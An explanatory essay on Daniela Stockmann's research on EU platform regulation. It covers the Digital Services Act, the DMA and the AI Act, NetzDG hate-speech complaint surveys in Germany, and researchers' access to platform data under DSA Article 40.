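# Daniela Stockmann on European platform and AI regulation

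## The three EU laws and Stockmann's account of platform regulation

Daniela Stockmann is a political scientist at the Hertie School, a public policy university in Berlin. She studies how governments, platform companies and citizens shape the rules of social media. She worked on China's platforms before turning to Europe's. She took a master's degree in Chinese Studies in London in 2001 and a doctorate in political science at the University of Michigan in 2007, according to *Prof. Daniela Stockmann*, a profile by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE). Her book *Media Commercialization and Authoritarian Rule in China* (2013) won the Goldsmith Book Prize. She taught at Leiden University before moving in 2017 to Hertie, where she is Professor of Digital Governance. In August 2023 the school announced her as the new director of its Centre for Digital Governance (Hertie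 School, 2023). She has advised the Dutch foreign ministry, and she advised the German president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, on his 2018 visit to China and on social media governance in 2021.

Between 2022 and 2024, the European Union adopted three major digital laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online services handle content and related harms. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) governs how the biggest technology firms treat their rivals, business customers and users. The AI Act covers artificial intelligence systems and the models they are built on. Nearly all of Stockmann's work on EU law is about the DSA, but the other two laws help show what the DSA leaves out.

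### What the laws require and who enforces them

Before the DSA, the main EU law for online intermediaries was the E-Commerce Directive of 2000. Under it, a company hosting other people's material was not liable for illegal items it did not know about. The DSA keeps that protection and adds duties that depend on what a service does and increase with its size. An internet access provider has to do little more than publish clear terms and report on any content it restricts. A web host must also give people a way to report illegal content and explain why it takes something down. Social networks and marketplaces must also run a complaints system for users who disagree with a decision, though small firms are exempt from most of these extra duties.

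The heaviest duties fall on very large online platforms (VLOPs) and search engines, defined as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Stockmann's blog post *How will the European Union govern social media platforms* (June 2023) points out that VLOPs include not only social media but also Booking.com and the clothing retailer Zalando. VLOPs must regularly assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning harms to society such as damage to elections or public health. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* (Griffin, 2025) notes that these risks also include damage to fundamental rights.

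Each member state appoints a national authority, the Digital Services Coordinator (DSC), to supervise the DSA in that country, while the European Commission takes the lead on VLOPs and can fine them up to 6% of global turnover. *Putting the DSA into Practice* connects the Commission's central role to serious failures in enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Under the GDPR, the authority of the country where a firm has its European seat leads the case, which left Ireland responsible for many of the largest American companies. The same work explains that governments had no obvious agency to choose as DSC because the DSA cuts across media, telecommunications, consumer, data protection, intellectual property and criminal law. In mid-2023, by Stockmann's account, France and Germany were turning to media and telecommunications regulators, while Luxembourg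 and Denmark were considering consumer protection and competition authorities.

The DMA sets competition rules in advance by giving "gatekeepers" a list of things they must and must not do. Under ordinary antitrust law, an authority has to prove harm case by case, usually years after the conduct began. A gatekeeper is a company whose service, such as an app store, search engine or messaging app, stands between many businesses and their customers. The Commission presumes that a company qualifies if it passes certain financial thresholds and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. In 2023 it named the first six gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Gatekeepers may not rank their own products above those of rivals, or combine a person's data across services without consent. They must let users take their data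 elsewhere, and must open their messaging services to smaller competitors that ask. Only the Commission enforces the DMA, though national competition authorities help. It can impose fines of up to 10% of global turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches.

The DMA's drafters wanted to avoid what had happened in the United States. *Digital Platform Governance at a Crossroads* (Das, Piddo and Ancel, 2026) summarises a closed conference that Stockmann's centre held with Columbia University in October 2025. With Congress deadlocked, American authorities had relied on lawsuits. Courts ruled three times that Google was a monopoly, but many observers thought the remedies proposed in the search case were inadequate, and the case against Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp was dismissed.

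The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI by the danger they pose. It bans a few outright, including social scoring and certain manipulative techniques. Systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place count as high-risk, and their makers must manage risks, document how the system works and allow for human oversight. Chatbots must disclose that they are machines. Most other AI systems face no new duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build products on. Their developers must publish a summary of the training data and supply technical documentation, and developers of the most capable models must also test for serious dangers and report incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities oversee most other systems.

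### Why self-regulation lost support

For most of their history, social media platforms have regulated themselves, setting and enforcing their own rules with little state involvement. In July 2020, while the Commission was still consulting on what would become the DSA, Stockmann, Lance Bennett, Alan Borning and Volker Wulf organised a workshop on what might replace self-regulation. Thalman (2020) reported in *Regulating hate speech and disinformation on social media platforms* that it was still unclear whether Europe would deal with harmful content by blocking it, increasing transparency or changing the platforms' business models. The workshop's title, "Tech Companies and the Public Interest", became the theme of a special issue of *Information, Communication & Society*. Stockmann's introductory article (2023) is subtitled "the role of the state in governing social media platforms".

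Her blog post of the same year explains the European answer for general readers, starting with the limits of content moderation, which means deciding what may stay online and what must be removed. Stockmann writes that platforms moderated from the beginning because they had to separate spam from material that users valued. As they grew, they handed the work to software, which by her figure now does 90% of it. Automatic tools sometimes remove posts that should have stayed (false positives) and leave up posts that should have gone (false negatives). Tightening the filter reduces false negatives but increases false positives. A better filter reduces both but can't eliminate them, and people disagree about where the line belongs, so whoever is in charge of moderation will face criticism.

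This is a good argument, but it counts against anyone who promises perfect moderation, including states, because a ministry deciding which posts to delete would face the same trade-off. Another of Stockmann's premises, the "knowledge gap", counts against self-regulation in particular. The companies know how their systems work and how they affect people, while policymakers and the public mostly don't. Outsiders therefore cannot tell an honest mistake from neglect or a profitable choice, and a company that assesses its own conduct has little reason to help them.

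The companies were also losing enthusiasm for self-regulation. Stockmann was a discussant at a Hertie School debate with Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president for global affairs. The school's announcement, *How to regulate the internet*, describes many tech companies as arguing that governments should decide how to regulate the internet. A cynical reading is that firms wanted someone else to blame for the rules they followed. Either way, the companies' position meant that by the time the Commission drafted the DSA, the dispute was over what form state involvement should take. Germany had already tried one form with its Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG), which required large social networks to handle complaints about illegal content within set times.

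### Co-regulation and the process-based approach

Scholars of regulation call the model behind the DSA co-regulation. The state sets duties and oversees compliance, while companies and other private bodies do much of the monitoring and rule-setting. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of platform moderation during an election, places co-regulation midway between voluntary self-regulation and ordinary statute, and describes it as a kind of enforced self-regulation. The reasoning is that company staff have expertise that regulators lack, and that outside supervision keeps them honest. Under the DSA's codes of conduct, for example, the Commission encourages platforms to agree on voluntary standards, which then help in applying the law.

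Simpson (2024) finds that this arrangement differs from the E-Commerce Directive mainly on its public side, which has a strong transnational network of European authorities that the older law lacked. Each of the 27 DSCs sends a member to the European Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission.

Co-regulation describes who regulates, while Stockmann's own term, "process-based approach", refers to what they regulate. The focus is on the procedures a platform must have, such as complaints, risk assessments, audits and data access, more than on which content it must remove. In her blog post, Stockmann explains how this works for VLOPs. The company creates an internal compliance department, which assesses the risks the service poses to society, including illegal content, effects on elections and harm to minors. Independent auditors then check the company every year. Researchers who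 pass a vetting process can obtain internal data, which Stockmann considers potentially the most powerful instrument of all. If any of these steps reveals a breach, the Commission can fine the company.

If false claims about voting dates circulated in the week before an election, for example, a content-based law would require the platform to delete them, and an official or court would have to decide which claims were false. Under the process-based approach, the platform should already have assessed how its recommendation system might spread such claims and decided what to do. The Commission can penalize the platform for a careless assessment or weak countermeasures without ruling on any individual post.

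Stockmann writes that the EU "decided to go a different route than content moderation", but a good deal of the DSA concerns moderation. It requires hosts to act on reports of illegal content and to explain removals, while national and other EU laws still define what is illegal. Her description fits best at the top tier, where the DSA requires companies to manage risks that can't be reduced to a list of forbidden posts.

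The first fine under the DSA fits her description well. Das and colleagues recount that in December 2025 the Commission fined X for transparency failures and misleading verification practices, neither of which concerns which opinions X leaves up. The company's owner still denounced the decision as censorship. Regulators evidently face free speech objections even when they regulate procedure, though they may have a better reply.

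A more serious worry is that the company itself identifies the risks, proposes the remedies and pays the auditor. In Stockmann's reading, the auditors' main objective is only to check whether the company has put its announced procedures into place. The text of the DSA is somewhat more demanding, since auditors must judge compliance with the law's duties, including the duty to reduce risks. Still, a platform that describes a risk narrowly may pass its audit without addressing the underlying harm. Critics of the DSA go further and argue that it confirms the platforms as gatekeepers of public speech, because relying on their procedures presupposes that they will keep that role.

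So far as the blog post gives an answer, Stockmann looks to the outside parties. She says success depends on whether member states can build agile institutions that work with societal actors, and she urged them to give their DSCs enough resources before the 2024 European elections. More than two years later, that condition seemed unmet in many places. According to Das and colleagues, participants at the Columbia conference thought that DSCs had the formal authority but often lacked the capacity to turn research findings into policy.

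### Other remedies, and the DMA

Several contributors to the special issue attributed the problem to how platforms make money. Landwehr, Borning and Wulf (2023), in *Problems with surveillance capitalism and possible alternatives for IT infrastructure*, criticise "surveillance capitalism", the business of collecting personal information on a large scale and using it to customise advertising and influence behaviour. According to the University of Siegen's *Surveillance Capitalism*, such a company has an interest in keeping people on the platform for as long as possible. If that is right, a yearly risk assessment leaves the underlying cause in place. Landwehr and colleagues want regulation and technology to develop together, with rules that require true informed consent and make rival services work with one another, and with open-source software, encryption and peer-to-peer systems. They also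 want different ownership structures for the services.

Bennett's contribution, "Killing the Golden Goose", offers a framework for regulating disruptive technologies. In a 2022 interview about the article on the podcast Social Media and Politics, *Technology Disruption, Democracy, and Principled Platform Regulation*, he discusses the values that should guide regulation and what tech companies' pursuit of disruption means for democracy. He starts from those values, whereas the DSA names broad harms and leaves much of the rest to procedure.

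The issue also includes a study by Irina Shklovski and Carolina Némethy of a hackathon where working engineers discussed ethical dilemmas in AI. When the engineers faced uncertainty, they looked for clear responsibilities, so that someone would be accountable if things went wrong. Shklovski and Némethy think familiar engineering practices can provide some of that certainty, but they also want to leave room for doubt because they think ethics cannot be reduced to a checklist. The same concern applies to the DSA's compliance departments, where a risk assessment could easily become a form to fill in.

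Of these proposals, interoperability has come closest to becoming EU law, through the DMA. The conference participants in Das and colleagues distinguished it from portability. Portability lets people move their data from one service to another, which makes it easier to leave. Interoperability lets services work together in real time, so a new service can compete without first persuading its users' friends to switch. The DMA includes some of both, though its interoperability duties are limited. Neither the DMA nor the DSA abolishes advertising based on personal data.

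Stockmann has said little on record about the DMA. Her June 2023 blog post mentions it once, as part of a package with the DSA. When she became director of the centre that August, she said in the Hertie School announcement that observers' concerns included "monopoly power" and the "galloping progress of artificial intelligence", but she did not link either to a particular law. Hertie School's *Publications*, a list of the centre's work up to 2024, includes no title that names the DMA. The 2025 conference discussed it at some length, but the summary attributes opinions only to unnamed participants, so they cannot be treated as hers.

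## User complaints about hate speech: the German test

Germany tried voluntary cooperation before it passed NetzDG in June 2017. The justice ministry set up a task force with the platforms to get them to react more strongly to hate speech and other illegal posts. The ministry judged the task force a failure, according to *Content Moderation and the Quest for Democratic Legitimacy*. The governing parties then presented NetzDG as a compliance law that would make German law the standard for deleting posts.

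### How a NetzDG complaint worked

NetzDG applied to social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany. Each had to offer a complaint form that users could find easily and use at any time. If a user reported a post as illegal, for instance because it incited hatred against a minority, the company had to judge it against German law. It had 24 hours, with some leeway, to remove anything "manifestly unlawful". For unlawful posts that were harder to judge, the limit was seven days, according to the record of a Bundestag hearing on the bill. If the company did not respond, the user could turn to the justice authorities. Companies that neglected their duties risked fines of up to €50 million. Those that received more than 100 complaints a year had to publish a report on the complaints twice a year.

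Facebook, Twitter and YouTube added the new form alongside their old one. Users in Germany could still report a post for breaking the platform's own community standards, and could now also report it under NetzDG. Only a NetzDG report triggered the legal deadline.

The law therefore relied on users to find illegal posts. In *Social media governance and strategies to combat online hatespeech in Germany*, Stockmann, Schlosser and Ksatryo (2023) describe this as co-production, the political economist Elinor Ostrom's term for a public service produced partly by people outside the organisation responsible for it. Under NetzDG, users reported posts, companies checked the reports and removed illegal posts, and the state could fine companies that did not comply.

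### Who used it

Stockmann and colleagues studied the public relations professionals who run social media accounts for ministries, companies, charities and political parties. They know the platforms' tools well, their pages attract abuse, and their employers have some influence with the platforms. One would expect them to be among the first to use a new legal right.

The researchers began with 18 interviews. A business that trained refugees received racist comments, some from its own employees. It deleted the comments and blocked the users. A games company received death threats after a school shooting and ignored them to avoid attracting more attention. The press officer of a large city's administration reported abuse to Twitter, but reported only the worst cases after Twitter did not react. In co-production terms, the city contributed less because its partner, Twitter, wasn't doing its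 share.

Two surveys followed, with the help of the German press officers' federation. In spring 2019, 566 people completed the first, a response rate of 2.84%. In early 2022, after an amendment required platforms to make their complaint forms easier to use, 363 people completed the second, a response rate of 3.03%. In 2019, 45% of respondents had encountered hate speech at work, compared with 51% in 2022. Those respondents indicated which of 13 responses they had chosen after the most recent incident. Only 6% in 2019 and 11% in 2022 had used NetzDG to complain to the platform or the Federal Office of Justice. In 2019, the most common response was to write an informative reply, and the least common was to complain to the Federal Office.

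By those percentages, about 15 people used NetzDG in the first survey and about 20 in the second. The increase is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but respondents also hid and deleted comments more often in 2022, so the friendlier forms may have contributed little to it.

### Differences between sectors

The researchers compared sectors using only the larger 2019 survey, which had 241 respondents who had experienced hate speech. They ran probit regressions, which model yes-or-no outcomes such as whether someone reported a post. In this model, each person has an underlying inclination to act and acts once it passes a threshold. A sector's coefficient measures how far working in it shifts that inclination, compared with working for a business, when age, organisation size and several other factors are equal.

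Public bodies had a coefficient of 0.48 for the older routes, meaning a report under community standards or a criminal complaint. The difference in percentage points depends on how many comparable business respondents used those routes. If 20% did, the public sector would be at about 36%; if 5% did, it would be at about 12%. The coefficient's sign gives the direction of the difference and its standard error indicates how much could be chance, but neither establishes that the sector caused it.

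Civil society groups and parties, which the researchers merged because only five party press officers had replied, stood out for using counterspeech (coefficient 0.86) and mobilising supporters (1.22). They were also the most likely to hide comments (0.99, compared with 0.72 for public bodies). Businesses had no typical response, though in a separate model they were more likely than the others to switch comments off.

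No sector differed significantly from the others in its use of NetzDG complaints. Stockmann and colleagues conclude that all sectors were equally unlikely to use them, but "equally" is too strong because so few people had used the law. The public sector's coefficient was 0.04 with a standard error of 0.38, so if 6% of business respondents complained under NetzDG, the data would be compatible with a public-sector figure between about 1% and 22%.

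One control variable deserves more attention than the article gives it. Respondents who said the incident had weighed heavily on them and their colleagues were significantly more likely to use NetzDG, but not the older reporting routes. People may have kept the legal complaint for the worst cases. That would make sense, because NetzDG covered only unlawful posts, while the survey's definition of hate speech included remarks as mild as "migrants are lazy!", which is unlikely to be a crime. The 6% is a share of all recent incidents, so the share of *illegal* posts that people reported under NetzDG could have been much higher.

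### Does low use mean little effect?

Stockmann and colleagues argue that complaint mechanisms only work if people use them, and that organisations are therefore unlikely to put much pressure on platforms this way. The first claim is hard to dispute for a law that relies on complaints, but whether the second holds depends on how reliable the survey is and what other effects the law may have had.

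About 3% of those contacted completed the surveys, so the percentages could be well off. The researchers reply that expert surveys look for relationships between factors and don't aim to be representative, but that is a better justification for the sector comparisons than for the 6% figure. Any error in that figure probably helps their case, though. Actual use may have been even lower, because people who answer a survey about hate speech probably care about it more than their colleagues do.

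There was also no survey from before the law. The article treats the starting point as zero, since nobody could have filed a NetzDG complaint before NetzDG existed. That is fair for measuring use of the new form, but it doesn't show whether NetzDG complaints replaced ordinary reports, or whether platforms took ordinary reports more seriously once large fines were possible.

I think the restriction to professionals is the more serious problem in applying the result to everyone else. A press officer can hide or delete a comment on the organisation's own page in seconds, but someone abused on a stranger's page can't, so they may have more reason to complain. The researchers call for a comparison with private users.

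Ordinary reports may also have served the same purpose as legal complaints. If a platform removes a post under its house rules, the person who reported it has what they wanted and no reason to file a legal complaint as well. Google's figures, which the article cites, are consistent with this, since complaints under NetzDG led to fewer removals than complaints under the platform's own guidelines. Better company data might have settled the question, but *From Reports to Reality* (2025) notes that the NetzDG transparency reports have been criticized for inconsistent categories and missing information.

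Griffin's earlier paper *New school speech regulation as a regulatory strategy against hate speech* (2022) offers some evidence on outcomes. It draws on interviews with civil society organisations, which thought that NetzDG had done little to make hate speech rarer or less visible and that its reporting tools failed the communities affected. Griffin also argues that reliance on individual complaints lets much hate speech escape deletion, and that faster deletion doesn't change the recommendation systems that spread it. The interviews record the impressions of interested parties, not measurements, but they come from a different group of people than the survey and point the same way. On balance, the evidence supports the claim that NetzDG's complaint form was a weak tool against hate speech, but it can't show that the law as a whole did nothing.

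### Complaints under the DSA

The DSA has applied in full since February 2024 and has largely replaced NetzDG. It also relies on user complaints, but gives users more places to submit them.

Under Article 16, anyone can notify a hosting service of content they consider illegal. The service must confirm receipt, decide and tell the person the result, but it has no 24-hour deadline. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a study of the law's effect on advertising, points out that a service need not explain why it refuses to remove something, but loses its liability protection if the item was illegal. Article 20 lets users appeal to the platform itself, and Article 21 lets them take the dispute to an independent body that a DSC has certified, whose decisions do not bind the platform. Both routes are open to people whose posts the platform restricted and to people whose notices it rejected, according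 to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Article 22 gives priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations with expertise in illegal content that a DSC has approved.

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected figures for the second half of 2025 from the eight largest social networks. The table shows how often each platform acted on a notice, first according to its own transparency report and then according to the Commission's public database of moderation decisions. The last column gives the figures for trusted flaggers from the platforms' reports.

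| Platform | Article 16 notices (report) | Article 16 notices (database) | Trusted flaggers (report) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 155,213 | 186,213 | 1,116 |
| Instagram | 89,275 | 81,599 | 476 |
| LinkedIn | 484 | 24,570 | none listed |
| Pinterest | 1,362 | 335 | 362 |
| Snapchat | 2,961 | 1,755,538 | 407 |
| TikTok | 95,993 | 59,412 | 120 |
| X | 388,095 | none listed | 922 |
| YouTube | 418,761 | 210,933 | 84 |

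The first two columns should roughly agree, but for several platforms they differ widely. By either count, notices led to only a very small share of the platforms' actions. By their own reports, the eight platforms acted on about 1.15 million Article 16 notices and took nearly 800 million actions on their own initiative under their terms and conditions. The database's count of notices is about twice as high.

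This looks like the German result on a larger scale, but the comparison is loose. The 800 million include 48 million actions against YouTube advertisements and presumably a great deal of spam. The table also leaves out notices that platforms rejected, and the totals don't separate out removals that began with a user's ordinary report under community guidelines. Stockmann and colleagues had proposed that transparency reports under both NetzDG and the DSA count such reports alongside users' legal complaints.

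Trusted flaggers ought to be the DSA's answer to the co-production problem, since they are specialists in making complaints. But they accounted for fewer than 3,500 actions in six months across the eight platforms, which is a tiny contribution. One reason is a lack of funding, as the title of *There is literally zero funding* (2026), a study of these organisations, indicates. The study also calls for better cooperation from platforms and tailored reporting standards.

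Users have been far more active in appealing platforms' decisions. In February 2026 the European Commission reported that users had challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems and that platforms had reversed 30% of them. So people use complaint rights in large numbers, at least when they want a lost post or account back. A person who reports hate speech against somebody else gains much less. That difference in motive may explain the German survey results better than any lack of awareness, and it means the appeal figures are not evidence that users will report hate speech.

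Few disputes reach the independent bodies. The Commission counted just over 1,800 about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and the platform's decision was overturned in 52% of closed cases. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, of which about a third fell within its remit. It believes that users' awareness depends partly on how prominently each platform points them to it. Eder, Russo and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that limited participation and information-sharing by platforms hinder the system, though Eder and Russo work for a dispute body.

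### The design of the reporting tools

Platforms also influence how many notices they receive, because they design the reporting forms. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram imposed unnecessary steps on people reporting illegal content. It also found that they appeared to use "dark patterns", or deceptive interface designs, which it considered "confusing and dissuading", as EUbusiness reported. Meta denied breaking the law.

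On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of Meta's promises legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20 (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026). Meta will fill in names and web addresses for signed-in users and stop urging them to consult a lawyer first. It will also separate reports of illegal content from reports of breaches of its own rules, and give people who appeal a text box to explain why. In return, the Commission closed these parts of its investigation.

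Complaining can take up to 20 clicks, which gives users a good reason not to do it and makes low use weaker evidence that they lack interest. Hate speech poses a further difficulty. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) observes that even experts struggle to tell illegal content from content that is harmful but lawful. Meta will let users pick from common categories instead of writing a legal explanation, but the examples in the press, such as fraud and illegal goods, are easier to recognise than incitement to hatred.

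About nine months after Germany's 2021 amendment required more user-friendly forms, about nine in ten of the professionals who had encountered hate speech still weren't using them. This precedent suggests that the transparency reports for the second half of 2027 will show a smaller change in notices on Facebook and Instagram than the sharp rise expected if awkward forms were the main obstacle.

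## Researchers' access to platform data under the DSA

Researchers have a stronger motive to help enforce the DSA than people who report hate speech, because they also need platform data for their research. In their policy brief *Implementing Data Access of the Digital Services Act*, Darius and Stockmann (2023) explain how public authorities could benefit from researchers' work. They published it in April 2023, while member states were still choosing their Digital Services Coordinators (DSCs). The brief's positions are not Stockmann's alone, since a footnote lists nine Hertie colleagues as co-authors, including Rachel Griffin, who criticized NetzDG's reliance on individual complaints.

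### The case for data access

The brief starts from the knowledge gap between the platforms and everyone else. Before the DSA, companies decided how much outsiders could learn. Many offered an application programming interface (API), which lets researchers' software request posts or statistics in bulk, but they could withdraw it at any time. Twitter announced the closure of its research API after Elon Musk bought the company. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal right to data. This right is strongest for "vetted researchers", whom a Digital Services Coordinator (DSC) has approved to receive data that is not public.

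Darius and Stockmann describe the arrangement as co-production, a term Stockmann's team also applied to user complaints. Officials lack the skills and staff to study platforms alone, so people outside government have to do part of the work. The DSA gives researchers the fairly narrow task of studying systemic risks and assessing what platforms do about them. The brief proposes five wider roles. Researchers create knowledge, educate the students who will later work in ministries and companies, and advise governments. They also act as watchdogs, looking out for lobbying and harmful policies, and as social innovators, noticing what platforms do well and suggesting new solutions.

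Some of these roles may conflict. A researcher acting as a watchdog has to criticise public authorities, and under Article 40 a public authority decides whether that researcher gets data. The law requires DSCs to be independent, which offers some protection, but a researcher with a pending application still has an obvious reason to soften criticism.

To protect users, the brief proposes stricter forms of access for more sensitive data. For less sensitive projects, researchers would use an API that supplies data with names removed or replaced by codes. More sensitive projects would need extended APIs or "sandboxes", closed test environments. The most sensitive would use a "data clean room", where researchers can analyse the data under tight security but not take it away. For example, counting how often people shared public posts would need only an API, while studying individual users' viewing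 histories might need a clean room.

The brief also reports a poll from a Hertie workshop on how to build a European regulator for social media. The organisers asked 82 experts which mechanism was the most powerful for enforcing oversight of large platforms. Data access came first with 35 votes (43%), followed by audits with 25, fines with 9, other mechanisms with 8 and risk assessment with 5. The organisers had invited these experts to discuss the subject, and any academics who chose data access were voting for a tool they might use themselves. The brief dates the workshop to February 2021, when the DSA was still a proposal, so nobody had yet seen these tools work under it.

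Audits, the runner-up in the poll, have since had a poor start. The DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, found the first audit reports, most of them by the Big Four accounting firms, "not very ambitious". Auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law or to examine systemic risks in any depth. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than the others, and X responded by hiring a different firm, BDO. Platforms cannot replace vetted researchers in this way, and that is a better argument for data access than the poll.

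### Three recommendations

In their brief, Darius and Stockmann first ask authorities to use research in policy-making. The DSA obliges vetted researchers to publish their results free of charge, but publication achieves little if no official reads them. Public bodies often have nobody to read them, and researchers mostly don't write for the news media. Darius and Stockmann therefore want DSCs to employ people to collect and process studies, and to use the list of vetted researchers to find experts. They also suggest letting researchers observe audits.

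Their second recommendation is that authorities be fast and flexible. They write that lawmakers deliberately kept the DSA's wording vague so that it could keep up with new technology, but vague wording only helps if officials can interpret it quickly. Their example, Meta's move into virtual reality, is now dated. A more recent one is ChatGPT, which the Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. The brief also warned governments to start early, because 22 of the 27 member states had missed the deadline for naming authorities under an earlier EU law on terrorist content.

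The brief's last recommendation is to balance the capacity of DSCs across the Union. The DSC of the country where a platform has its EU seat decides on requests for that platform's data, so a company might move to a country with a weak or lenient DSC. The brief also recommends that Ireland's DSC be stronger than average, since most VLOPs have their European headquarters there. The two recommendations are compatible if "balanced" means in proportion to workload. In the Hertie School's announcement of the brief, Stockmann said that national bodies "must be adequately positioned and equipped to take on global tech giants". She also called for Europe-wide minimum standards for their powers.

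It is plausible that firms will choose where to locate based on the regulator, but Darius and Stockmann give no example of a platform that moved to avoid this kind of scrutiny, and they acknowledge that low taxes currently keep companies in Ireland. The Irish authority needs strengthening whether or not any firm moves.

### How an Article 40(4) request works

Article 40(4) covers data that platforms do not show the public, such as deleted posts, personal recommendation histories and the results of internal experiments. Researchers could not use this provision until the Commission had issued detailed rules in a delegated act. The rules came into force on 29 October 2025, when the Commission also launched an online portal for applications, according to *Stronger enforcement of the Digital Services Act through data access* (2025), a notice from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's DSC.

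In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their own application, one of the first. Their team of three, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for posts that TikTok's research API failed to supply, and for unpublished material such as reported content and the company's internal moderation guidelines.

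An applicant has to name the systemic risk under study, in this case harm to elections, and explain why the project needs each type of data and for how long. Each researcher must prove that they belong to a research organisation and are independent of commercial interests. They must also disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure and promise to publish the results for free. They do not have to live in the EU, though the risk they study must concern it.

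Researchers can find it difficult to request the right data because they do not know what a platform stores. The delegated act requires platforms to publish catalogues of available data, and Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* that researchers may also request data not listed there. The act is also meant to limit what platforms learn about the research. It requires less information than an earlier draft, which called for an abstract of the project. Researchers had worried that a company that knew what they were looking for could tamper with the data.

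Researchers can apply to the DSC in their own country or in the country where the platform is based. The Dutch team applied to the Dutch DSC, which checked the application and gave an opinion. Only the Irish DSC, Coimisiún na Meán, could decide on it, because TikTok's EU seat is in Ireland. If the Irish DSC approves an application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", an order that specifies the data and the conditions of access.

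| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Check the application and decide on a reasoned request | Both DSCs, with the final decision in the platform's country | 80 working days, or longer if justified |
| Ask for changes to the request | Platform | 15 days |
| Accept or reject the changes | DSC in the platform's country | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Start mediation, if the DSC agrees to it | DSC in the platform's country | 20 working days |
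| Finish mediation | Platform and DSC, with a mediator | 40 working days |

A platform can ask for changes to a request only if it does not have the data or if providing access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative. The platform pays for any mediation, and if mediation fails, the latest version of the request stands. The DSC decides case by case whether researchers receive the data on their own systems or analyse it in a secure environment. This approach keeps the principle of proportionality behind the brief's tiers but does not use fixed categories.

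Seiling and colleagues calculate that the data access process takes at most 175 working days, or close to nine months, and think this limit makes research easier to plan. That is probably optimistic, since a Digital Services Coordinator can extend the first step. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a briefing by the Irish law firm Matheson, says a platform may be able to challenge a reasoned request through the appeal routes in Irish broadcasting law.

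### Public data under Article 40(12)

The procedure is much simpler for data that anyone can see on a platform, such as the number of shares on a politician's posts. Researchers apply directly to the company, which must provide access without undue delay and, where technically possible, in real time. They need not belong to a research organisation, so a charity that monitors elections can apply too. This right has existed since February 2024.

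The drawback is that the company vets the people who want to study it. Seiling and colleagues found that Snap's application form had 8 questions and Meta's had 55, including one about the applicant's date of birth. Some platforms turned researchers away for living outside the EU, which the law does not allow as a reason, and others kept asking applicants to narrow their projects. According to the research blog snurb.info, tracking based on reports from platforms and researchers shows that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. Researchers with access have still complained of gaps and errors in the data, and Goanta and Iamnitchi call TikTok's research API "mysteriously incomplete and buggy".

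### The brief's warnings and the first requests

Darius and Stockmann were right to worry about the February 2024 deadline for appointing DSCs. Germany's law naming the Bundesnetzagentur took effect only that May. In May 2025 the Commission said it would take Czechia, Cyprus, Poland, Portugal and Spain to the EU Court of Justice for not naming a DSC or not giving it the powers it needed. But the Commission itself caused the longest delay. It asked for evidence on the delegated act in the month the brief appeared, published a draft in October 2024 and adopted the final text in July 2025. Vetted access therefore began about 20 months after the DSA applied in full, and faster national authorities could not have brought it forward.

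The Irish regulator took about 80 working days to answer the Dutch team's application and rejected it in February 2026. The application failed on five of seven criteria. The regulator found, among other things, that the team had not justified the data and time frames well enough or shown that it met the security requirements. It also did not accept that the team members qualified as researchers, because they had sent the supporting documents in a language that is not official in Ireland.

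One refusal does not establish a pattern, and Goanta and Iamnitchi partly blame themselves for it because they applied before much of the official guidance had appeared. Still, two members of their team had taken part in a pilot programme on Article 40, so most applicants would have known less than they did. They had prepared their application to the standard of a research grant, but concluded that an application is a legal procedure under Irish law that needs support from a university's lawyers, data protection officers and security staff.

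The European Commission reported that DSCs across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Most concerned social media, and common topics were illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. Seiling and colleagues describe Ireland as a potential bottleneck, and Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that poor applications will slow its queue. Yet 49 applications in nearly seven months is few for a right open to researchers worldwide. The effort of applying seems to have discouraged applications at least as much as the Irish queue has, although some researchers may have been waiting to see how the first cases went.

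The pilot raised similar concerns. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, draw on 18 months of work between researchers, the Commission and DSCs, with support from the European Research Council. They expected vetting to be slow at first because scientists focus on evidence and officials on liability. They also describe a vicious circle in which researchers need data to win grants but need grants to pay for the work of getting data. Global Partners Digital (2026) likewise expects the procedure to favour well-resourced institutions.

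In the pilot's meetings, several platforms were reluctant to share data directly. One suggestion was that researchers state their hypotheses and let the company test them. Pierri and colleagues object that companies' research tends to favour companies, and cite an earlier collaboration with Meta during the 2020 US election. A later analysis found that the study had not disclosed temporary changes to the algorithm, so the published results made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were. The pilot's members are not neutral, since they want the data, but this example explains why they insist on handling it themselves.

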